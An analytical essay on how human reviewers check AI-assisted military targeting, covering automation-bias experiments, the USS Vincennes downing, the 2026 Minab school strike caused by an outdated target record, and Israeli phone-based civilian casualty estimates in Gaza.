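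Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The countdown made these mistakes larger but no more common. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The experts also moved further towards the AI's number, averaging 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

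The AI still helped overall. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 with its advice. A hurried reviewer can therefore be more accurate with AI advice than without it, yet be worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes than a reviewer with more time.

A second experiment used face matching, which Israeli soldiers also used to confirm people whom Lavender had flagged. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first decided whether the two photographs showed the same person, then saw the result from a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time.

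Participants changed their decision in 17.7 percent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8 percent after seeing them for ten. This was partly because their first answers were worse after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often. When the system was wrong, its verdict cut the number of correct answers by 44 percent in the two-second trials and 31 percent in the ten-second ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few for a good test. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found no significant effects of time pressure.

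Whether a reviewer catches the machine's mistakes may depend heavily on whether they see its advice before or after making their own judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, reviews earlier experiments in which people under time pressure seem to have been more likely to stick with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision.

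Participants in the aircraft, robot and face-matching experiments all gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an analyst working from Lavender or the Gospel starts with the recommendation. If the earlier experiments are a good guide, haste would make that analyst more likely to accept the machine's answer, and experiments that ask for the human's answer first would understate the problem.

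Knowing that a decision is important does not reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake relied on AI about as well as the others, but tended to defer more often to wrong advice. Overall, participants who took longer to decide were better at keeping their own correct answers, but they also rejected more correct advice. That pattern shifted when the stakes were raised, and the paper concludes that higher stakes led people to rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. Extra time may therefore protect an analyst less when lives depend on the decision.

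A faster check is not necessarily more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking AI agents' work and tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A commander who judged such reviewers' accuracy by their confidence would be misled.

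### The USS Vincennes

The usual military example of algorithm aversion is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down the airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

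In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the Aegis system as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people had to do that. The system did get the altitude right. Its recordings show the airliner climbing steadily, while a crew member repeatedly told his colleagues that it was descending towards the ship.

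The mistake began minutes earlier, when an operator picked up a military transponder signal and announced an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left. From then on, much of the air-defence team was convinced that a fighter was approaching. Navy medical specialists suggested that the man who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that doesn't fit their expectations.

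The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other members of the team also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain may therefore have been hearing one man's error repeated by several people.

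The computer system was partly at fault. *The Fog of War*, by the naval historian Samuel Cox (2018), reports that the captain asked about the airliner by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The crew replied that 4474 was descending, which was true of the Navy jet. The investigation also found that the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

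The captain had less than a minute for his final decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the matter, given the remaining uncertainties and how little time was left. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not part of the fight. The captain had in effect presumed that the aircraft was hostile and waited for proof that it wasn't.

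Too much faith in the machine also played a part. The Vincennes crew had misread their instruments, but Cox writes that David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its superior radar, had better information than he did.

### From the laboratory to a targeting office

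The error rates in these experiments are hard to compare because the researchers divided by different totals. The rate below for Hua and colleagues uses their combined counts from all three viewing times.

| Experiment | Participants | How often they gave way | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | 8.3% | Trials with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young members of the public | 18.2% | Trials with wrong AI advice |
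| Hua and colleagues | Adults online | 17.8% | Trials with a wrong system verdict |
| Holbrook and colleagues | University sample | 58.3% | Trials in which the robot disagreed |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Adults online | 67.3% | Trials in which the robot disagreed |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | 7% | All assessments with AI advice |

None of these percentages can be used as the error rate of an analyst in Gaza or at US Central Command. In some ways the analyst is better placed than the participants. An analyst may have several hours, colleagues to ask and the option of requesting more intelligence, while Holbrook's participants saw a symbol only briefly.

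In other ways, laboratory conditions are much easier than operational ones. A cadet who disagreed with the AI lost nothing, while an Israeli intelligence officer who rejected a recommendation was one target further from the day's expected total and might have had to explain this to a superior. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so tiredness can hardly have mattered, and nobody died if they were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not imitate well. Time pressure in a targeting office usually comes from the number of cases too, so the same limitation applies.

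The cadets had also seen everything they needed to identify the aircraft, so the study tested whether they would use it. With Lavender, the evidence that a flagged man was a civil defence worker might have been in another database or known only to his neighbours. In that case, an analyst who read the file carefully and without bias would still have missed the mistake.

The aircraft experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that it could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. In targeting, an analyst would make this kind of error by assuming that a building has no protected status because no alert appeared beside it.

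Soldiers' accounts of their own scepticism are not a safe guide to whether they will check a machine's output. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. But one participant called the system "useful for intel" despite not trusting its advice. Analysts receive recommended targets as intelligence, so moral distrust of machines may not lead them to check the targets.

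The face-matching results raise a more basic doubt about human review, because it made the final decisions less accurate. Participants were right 65.3 percent of the time alone and 78.9 percent with the system's help, but the system alone was right 92.3 percent of the time. Participants accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. An officer could cite this to support B.'s view that the program's statistics were more trustworthy than a soldier's judgement.

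The comparison holds only where the human has no information beyond what the system has. Participants saw the same two photographs as the system and were worse at comparing them. Someone who knew the man in the picture could have corrected the system even if they were bad at matching faces. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which combining separate human and machine decisions gave better results than either alone. An analyst who rereads Lavender's data is in much the same position as the participants, unless they also consult an independent source that gives them information the program lacks.

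All these experiments test individuals who are free to disagree. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams to study the harm that bad procedures can do when no individual is biased. B.'s protocol required so little of him that he could have scored perfectly on the aircraft test and still approved the same names.

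## Keeping a target's record current: the school strike in Minab

A reviewer can read a target file carefully, question the software's suggestion and still approve the wrong building, because the file may describe the place as it was years ago. Corroboration confirms what a site was when the evidence was collected. Soldiers may later move out and a clinic or a school may move in. The legal test is what the site is at the time of the attack, so a confirmation becomes less reliable the longer it goes without being repeated.

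Suppose an army has 1,000 fixed targets, all correctly identified at first, and 2 percent of such sites change use each year. After seven years, about 130 of the records will be wrong. Even if only 0.5 percent change each year, about 34 will be wrong. A second source from the same period as the first doesn't help catch these errors. An informant's report and a satellite photograph from 2015 may be independent evidence of what stood on a site that year, but neither can show whether the site has changed by the time of a strike in 2026.

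On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern town of Minab. Unlike in the cases involving Lavender, there is no evidence that software first identified the target. People had entered the site in US records years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry before the launch.

### A school beside a naval compound

US records listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. The school was a two-storey building on land that had been part of the compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, describes commercial satellite images of new walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. Builders appear to have finished this work by 2017. An image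 from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground.

The school operated openly. In a March Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) notes that Reuters had found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings and says that an internet search could have prevented the disaster.

A U.S. intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed that the Minab site looked different, according to earlier Bloomberg reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. One person familiar with the matter said the analyst submitted remarks about it in 2019. But the analyst wrote them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and the information never reached military commanders. The New York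 Times had reported that an analyst noticed several years ago that the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. The two reports may well concern the same analyst, so they don't establish that two people flagged the site.

Over the following years, people reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. Public accounts don't explain what they looked at. If they only reread the entry, or checked that the building still stood at the listed coordinates, their reviews added no evidence about who was using it. A file with several recent review dates could then have looked well maintained to a commander even though its description of the site was years out of date.

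The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. That would date the pictures to about 2019, after the walls were finished and the image with the play markings was taken. Depending on their angle and resolution, the pictures may already have shown a school, in which case an analyst could have spotted the mistake without a new photograph.

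Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared older and newer pictures. This is plausible if they saw a new wall, which any base might have, but less plausible if they saw a painted playground.

### The strike and the death toll

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds on a Saturday, while classes were in session. A preschool teacher told Drop Site News that the first explosion shattered her classroom's windows and a second quickly followed. She led her five- and six-year-olds to the street and told them not to look back at the burning school.

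The latest detailed count is at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. It comes from Drop Site's interviews with teachers, parents and first responders, as reported in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview broadcast in October. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran appears to have reached the same total. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two American strikes that day, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. However, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters article, describes the 22 as killed or injured, so the exact match may be a coincidence.

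Other published totals range from "more than 150" to "nearly 200". *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175 on March 11. Later that month, the *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (OHCHR, 2026) cited "a reported 168". Bloomberg's September investigation gave more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, slightly more than Drop Site's figure for children.

Nobody has publicly reconciled these figures. Some of the difference comes from timing, since the higher early totals date from the first weeks, when rescuers were finding body parts rather than whole bodies. Some comes from adding the two strikes together, as the mission did to reach 178. The sources also differ. Reuters attributes the mission's total for Minab to Iranian officials, while Drop Site's reporters spoke to people who were there. The US has published no count.

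### A database from the 1980s

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs", according to the Los Angeles Times.

The Pentagon is replacing MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule and both systems are in use. A non-public targeting document that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, two months after the strike, still calls MIDB the authoritative source of target intelligence.

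The same document describes MIDB as the national database for all target lists and all no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected places. This weakens one of the precautions that the US law-of-war manual recommends, checking a target's location against the no-strike lists. If nobody has updated MIDB to show that a building is now a school, the building can remain on a target list and be missing from the no-strike list, and the check would find no conflict. Checking one part of MIDB against another is therefore a poor substitute for checking a source outside it. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on a no-strike list.

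The missing link that kept the 2019 remark out of MIDB affected more than one tool. People familiar with the systems said that at least two databases in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to the authoritative one, and that the problem continues. An analyst who notices a playground therefore also has to get someone to change the official entry. The April document acknowledges that the military has no single system connecting all the places where targeting happens, and it tells commands not to rely on local databases.

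The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB and MARS, did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the deficiencies, the delays or the mislabelled school. It said its analysts draw on all sources, including imagery, intercepted signals and human informants. That describes how an analyst should write an entry, but not how often anyone must review it.

American staff have updated old records before when a conflict seemed likely. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and some intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies set out to update their records of several thousand old targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

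### The last days of February

The planners of the Iran campaign had much less time to finalize their list. In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about three times the daily average for the first 38 days. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the order shortened the time for finalizing targets and created a sense of urgency.

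In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including assessing how each one served the aims of the operation. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. They could in principle have used the hours saved to check the oldest entries in the list. Looking at a recent image and searching the internet might take 15 minutes per target, or 250 hours for 1,000 targets, which about 30 analysts could do in one long day. These checks would have been less thorough than the North Korean update, but they might well have been enough to find a school with a public listing and a painted playground.

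The shortage of time was partly the attacker's choice, as in the dispute over Israel's first 100 hours in Gaza. The planners wanted speed so they could paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. Surprise was a good reason to hit many targets at once, but a weaker reason to include a fixed site whose imagery was seven years old, because planners could have left that site until someone had looked at it again.

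The military had also cut the staff who might have checked the target's record. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled most of the teams that work to reduce civilian harm. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that several of these teams had lost roughly 90 percent of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left. The team at US Central Command, the command that carried out the strike, went from ten people to one. At an hour per target, one person would need 125 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need 12.5.

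No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the staff cuts and to a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Given that decision, even a fully staffed team might not have seen the file. The review was never mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. It would have included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around the target, assessing whether non-combatants were present and developing lower-risk ways to strike.

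According to the Los Angeles Times article, it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. Someone mapping the civilian surroundings has to find out what every nearby building is for, whereas an intelligence analyst checking a naval base looks for evidence of the navy. But a reviewer who relied on MIDB alone would have found the same wrong entry.

### Whether anyone vetted the site

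When a commander orders optional vetting, officials review any disagreement about what a target is and any new imagery of it. Both reviews would have been useful in Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the campaign, but this general statement doesn't show whether anyone vetted the school, or how thoroughly.

If Central Command did not vet the site, the failure was procedural, and a requirement to vet every target on the opening list might have prevented it. If staff did vet the site, the problem is harder to fix. They would have met that requirement and still missed the disagreement that mattered, probably because it was recorded in a tool they had no reason to open. An investigator should therefore ask for the vetting record and a list of the systems the vetters searched.

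Former military leaders told Albergotti that in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, people check the targets again to confirm that they are legitimate. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly send the target for analysis by computer vision software, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab.

The software is better than people at finding small changes between images, but staff use it only after someone has noticed something odd. A person who sees nothing wrong in an old picture won't ask for the comparison that would show what has changed. Running the comparison automatically on every target with old imagery would avoid this, though people would still have to interpret the results.

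### Humans, Maven or the data

Right after the strike, many critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, rejected this. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists over many years, and said this group had missed the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. He also reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the compound was neither unknown nor moving.

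By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry were giving Bloomberg an account that put more emphasis on how staff had used the AI in Maven. They agreed that the underlying intelligence was outdated and that people had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, but said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The site went into the system with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. The officials could not say why staff expected this of Maven.

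Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Another person said that Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind targets. This suggests that Maven lacked such a check in February, at least in that form, and that the staff who counted on one were mistaken.

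The three explanations have different implications for human checks.

| Explanation | Who gives it | What it implies about a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts missed the school or failed to record it | Former officials and others, in Albergotti | More reviews of the same kind would add little, and automated comparison with maps and new images could help |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Officials in the inquiry, in the Los Angeles Times | People can catch the error, but may stop looking if they think software has looked already |
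| Maven's maker was not responsible for the data or its deficiencies | Palantir, in the Los Angeles Times | The military could not count on the software, so its own staff had to check |

The explanations are largely compatible, because they concern different stages. Albergotti's sources explain how a wrong entry got into the database and stayed there, and the inquiry's officials explain why nobody caught it in 2026. Staff who wrongly expect a program to make a check have also made a human error, so the choice between blaming humans and blaming AI is partly false.

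The September account deserves more weight on the second stage. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, and not all of them had direct knowledge, whereas the officials in the inquiry had access to its evidence. But those officials are anonymous, Bloomberg doesn't say how many made the point about Maven, and outsiders cannot check that point without the report. Palantir has a commercial interest in denying fault, though Congress could check the company's description of its responsibilities against the contract.

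The March explanation also underrates human analysts. One of them noticed that the site had changed seven years before the strike, but that remark did not reach the people choosing targets. Closer review of satellite images would not have fixed this, nor would a better program that read only the official database. Albergotti is right that AI could have searched Iranian listings or compared old and new photographs, but someone would have had to set it to do so.

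If the officials are right about Maven, the staff made an error of omission, a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test. The lack of a warning was evidence that the site was still a base only if Maven was checking for signs that it wasn't. This kind of misplaced trust can make targeting less safe even when the software does everything its maker promised. Before Maven, an analyst with an old file knew that nobody else was checking its age, but an analyst who believes that the software checks every file has a reason to move on without checking.

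### The UN finding

The UN mission, a group of independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had launched an indiscriminate attack on the school, which would be a war crime. It said the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building and found no evidence that anyone had used it for military purposes. It also concluded that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target, which Article 57 requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

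The last point is the most contentious. The mission said that the US attacked the building while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and was reckless about that possibility. But according to Bloomberg, the 2019 remark never reached commanders, so they may have had no specific warning about this school. They could still have known of a general risk, since the Government Accountability Office had criticized the database six years earlier and staff had found very old records for other countries. The public evidence doesn't settle the legal question of whether such general knowledge amounts to recklessness about one building. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

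The mission's account of the intelligence also differs from Bloomberg's. According to the Reuters article in The Straits Times, the mission said that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old record of a naval facility and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true. A recent tip about a commander might have made the old record look confirmed, because both would have indicated that the site was military. But a tip that a commander was somewhere in the compound would not show what the building on the other side of the wall was used for.

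The mission called on the US to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It also wanted independent investigations of alleged violations by all sides. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

### An unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. Turse reported that by March 11 a preliminary military investigation had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. One person familiar with the matter said the general's team submitted its report in April and that Central Command was still reviewing it months later.

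The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, because "other nations have Tomahawks". In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and on July 14 he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". The inquiry's officials have said nothing to contradict the claim that the strike was unintentional, but that claim doesn't answer the criticism that the military failed to verify the target.

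Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported one such demand on July 13 in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* includes both that account and the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was ongoing. A month earlier, officials had said that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

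The strike also featured in an attempt to impeach Hegseth. The resolution cited the cuts to the office for reducing civilian harm, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* reported that the House voted 211 to 204 on November 10 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it. Hegseth dismissed the charges as "partisan policy disagreements". Democrats could try again after they take control of both chambers in January 2027.

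The midterms passed without a report. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on reporting in The Atlantic, noted that the US had still not given the causes of the strike. The Pentagon had published no findings by early December.

Congress may use the annual defence bill to obtain the Pentagon's final report on the strike. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the report and of other investigations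 into civilian harm.

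## Estimating the civilians nearby, and how errors compound

Even when a target's record is correct and current, planners need to estimate how many civilians are nearby. That estimate helps determine who may approve the strike, and an error in it can lead to as many deaths as misidentifying the target.

### Counting the people in one building

The most reliable methods deal with one building at a time. According to three officers who spoke to Kingsley, Israeli intelligence staff sometimes hacked a target's phone and listened to the conversations around him. They could sometimes also tell which way he was facing and how many floors he had climbed. As a further precaution, officers sometimes tried to trace the phones of the building's other known pre-war residents. This could take more than an hour.

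Another method is to call the residents. A soldier quoted in the NZ Herald thought that without AI the army might have phoned people to see if they were home, which would have been more accurate but far slower. In Lebanon, an Israeli officer used a call to separate a target from his family. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) gives relatives' account of the last hours of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. The officer called him during a family visit in February 2026 and asked whether he wanted to die with the people around him or alone, and Turmus answered "Alone." Few targets would agree to leave their families in this way, and a target who knows that a strike is coming may escape.

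Knowing a target's exact location also reduces the number of people at risk. New Lines Magazine describes an Israeli strike in Beirut that killed a man in one room of an apartment while his wife and child survived. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon targeting adviser, thought the planners had probably combined phone location with human intelligence. But he attributed the family's survival to "pure luck" and believed the planners had been willing to accept their deaths.

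All of this takes time and needs working phones. Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley that early in the Gaza war officers often lacked the time or resources for such surveillance, particularly when tracking low-ranking militants. Despite this shortage, the army could probably have checked a good share of the homes it bombed if it had made this a priority, because spending an hour tracing residents for every target would have taken less than a fifth of the target centre's daily staff hours.

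### An estimate from phone signals

Officers routinely used a much faster method, which 17 soldiers and officials described to Kingsley. The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. This gave the sector's occupancy rate, meaning the share of its pre-war residents thought to be still there. Officers typically assumed that people had left every building in the sector at the same rate:

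*civilian estimate = building's pre-war residents × sector's occupancy rate*

Abraham's sources described a similar program in the text that Green Social Thought reposted. The program estimated how many people had lived in a house from the size of the building and a list of its residents. If half the neighbourhood had left, it counted five people in a house that normally held 10. Some results weren't whole numbers. The sources said that, to save time, the army didn't watch the houses to check the estimates.

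The army also used phone data to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza. By October 16, 2023, its system showed that about 700,000 of the region's 1.1 million residents had gone south, according to Infostart's *Így célozza támadásait Izrael a Gázai övezetben* (2023), a Hungarian summary of New York Times reporting. An error of several percentage points hardly matters when tracking an evacuation, but it matters far more when officers use the same kind of data to decide whether anyone is in a particular house.

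A colour code made the results quick to read. The soldier in the NZ Herald said his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The system showed green for a building that was at most 25 percent occupied, which was enough to pass it to a commander for a decision. ReadWrite's *Israel is tracking Gaza's cellphone data to inform military operations* gives the same threshold for neighbourhoods, which turned green once at least 75 percent of residents had left. Infostart recounts that soldiers phoned some residents of Rimal, a wealthy district of Gaza City, to ask them to leave, and later told pilots that the area had gone green.

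Green refers to the share of residents who remain, so it can cover very different numbers of people. If 25 percent remain, a house that had eight residents holds two and a tower that had 200 holds 50, but both are green. A commander who sees only the colour can't tell how many people a strike might kill, which is the number the army's own limits restrict.

Some planners had better information than this. According to the NZ Herald, two people told the Post that the software also used image recognition on drone footage to count people in an area. That would help if the footage was recent and showed the building itself. The soldier's unit seems to have had only the formula, and he was stunned by how simple it was.

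### How many deaths the rules allowed

Kingsley describes four levels of risk in Israeli military protocols. Level Zero forbids soldiers to put any civilians at risk. Level One allows up to five civilian deaths in a strike, Level Two up to 10 and Level Three up to 20. In earlier wars against Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. The limit rarely reached 10 or more, though the real toll was sometimes much higher.

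The order of October 7, 2023 made Level Three the standard. Mid-ranking officers could risk 20 civilian lives in a single strike, even to kill a low-ranking fighter at home with his relatives. They needed a senior commander's permission only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic. Four officers said that senior generals or politicians occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians when the target was one of a handful of Hamas leaders.

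A second order, at 10:50 p.m. on October 8, allowed each day's strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians in total. Military officials called it a precaution to cap the number of strikes, but the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt told Kingsley's team that officers might read it as a quota. The limit was tight relative to the number of targets. At about 750 targets a day, it would have allowed an average of two endangered civilians for every three targets. The army removed the limit two days later.

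Witnesses disagree about how many civilian deaths were allowed in a strike on a junior militant. One source in +972 Magazine's Lavender report said the limit was 20 in the first weeks, and another said 15. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, recalled that officers hardly counted civilians in the first week. He said the limit then fell to five, which made attacks very difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it, and later rose again. These accounts may describe different units or dates. All of these limits are far above the American one that General Peter Gersten described from the war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, which was typically zero for a low-level commander. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command.

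Israel's two strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, illustrate the change. In August 2014, before bombing his home, Israeli officers phoned two neighbours to warn of a strike nearby. The air force then dropped a small projectile on the house as a final warning, a practice called a "roof knock". Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On October 10, 2023, an aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on a three-storey building where he was visiting his siblings. According to Gaza health records that Kingsley cites, the bomb killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour, the youngest of them two months old.

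The October 7 order made roof-knock warnings optional, and officers said they became rare. But a warning that empties a house also lets the target leave, so an army that wants to kill a particular man usually can't give one. It can still count the people around him, or wait until he is somewhere else. The IDF confirmed that it had been targeting a member of Islamic Jihad but declined to give details, so outsiders don't know how many civilians the planners expected to kill or which limit applied to a man of his rank.

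Undercounting civilians also makes a limit less strict in practice. If officers count only half the people in a building, a limit of 10 works like a limit of 20. The tighter rule of November 2023 set the threshold for special permission at more than 10 civilians for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. Undercounting by half would have entirely cancelled that improvement.

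### Why a building may hold four times the estimate

Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war, and the sector's occupancy rate is now estimated at 25 percent. The model's estimate for the building is then 10 people. If half the people still in the sector have phones that are off or out of power, the true rate is 50 percent and 20 is the better estimate. If displaced relatives have doubled that number, 40 people are inside. The table assumes that a strike kills everyone present.

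| What is true of the building | People inside | Lowest risk level that allows the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The phone count is right and nobody has moved in | 10 | Level Two |
| Half the remaining people's phones are off | 20 | Level Three |
| Displaced relatives have also doubled the number | 40 | None |

Power and network outages in Gaza made the phone error likely, because an outage looks much like an evacuation in phone data unless the army corrects for it. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza and that the only power station had stopped working, so people struggled to charge their phones. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) reports that a near-total communications blackout, the latest in a series, began on the evening of December 4, 2023.

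The effect of children on the estimate depends on what the software compares. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for some 2.3 million people, fewer than one for every two residents. The soldier in the NZ Herald said his unit estimated the number of people present from the number of phones, then divided that by the number who were supposed to live there. If nobody corrected for people without phones, a completely full district would look less than half occupied. Kingsley's witnesses describe a better method, which compares current phone use with pre-war phone use, so small children are missing from both figures. It still underestimates how many people are present where those who stayed have fewer phones each than those who left, as might be true of elderly people and families with many small children.

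The list of pre-war residents may also be wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the data gave population figures consistent with a 10-year-old census, population movements, Israel's military presence and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the army used it. If planners relied on figures that old, they would have missed many children, since more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*. A list that named only 30 of the building's 40 residents would reduce the estimate from 10 to 7.5.

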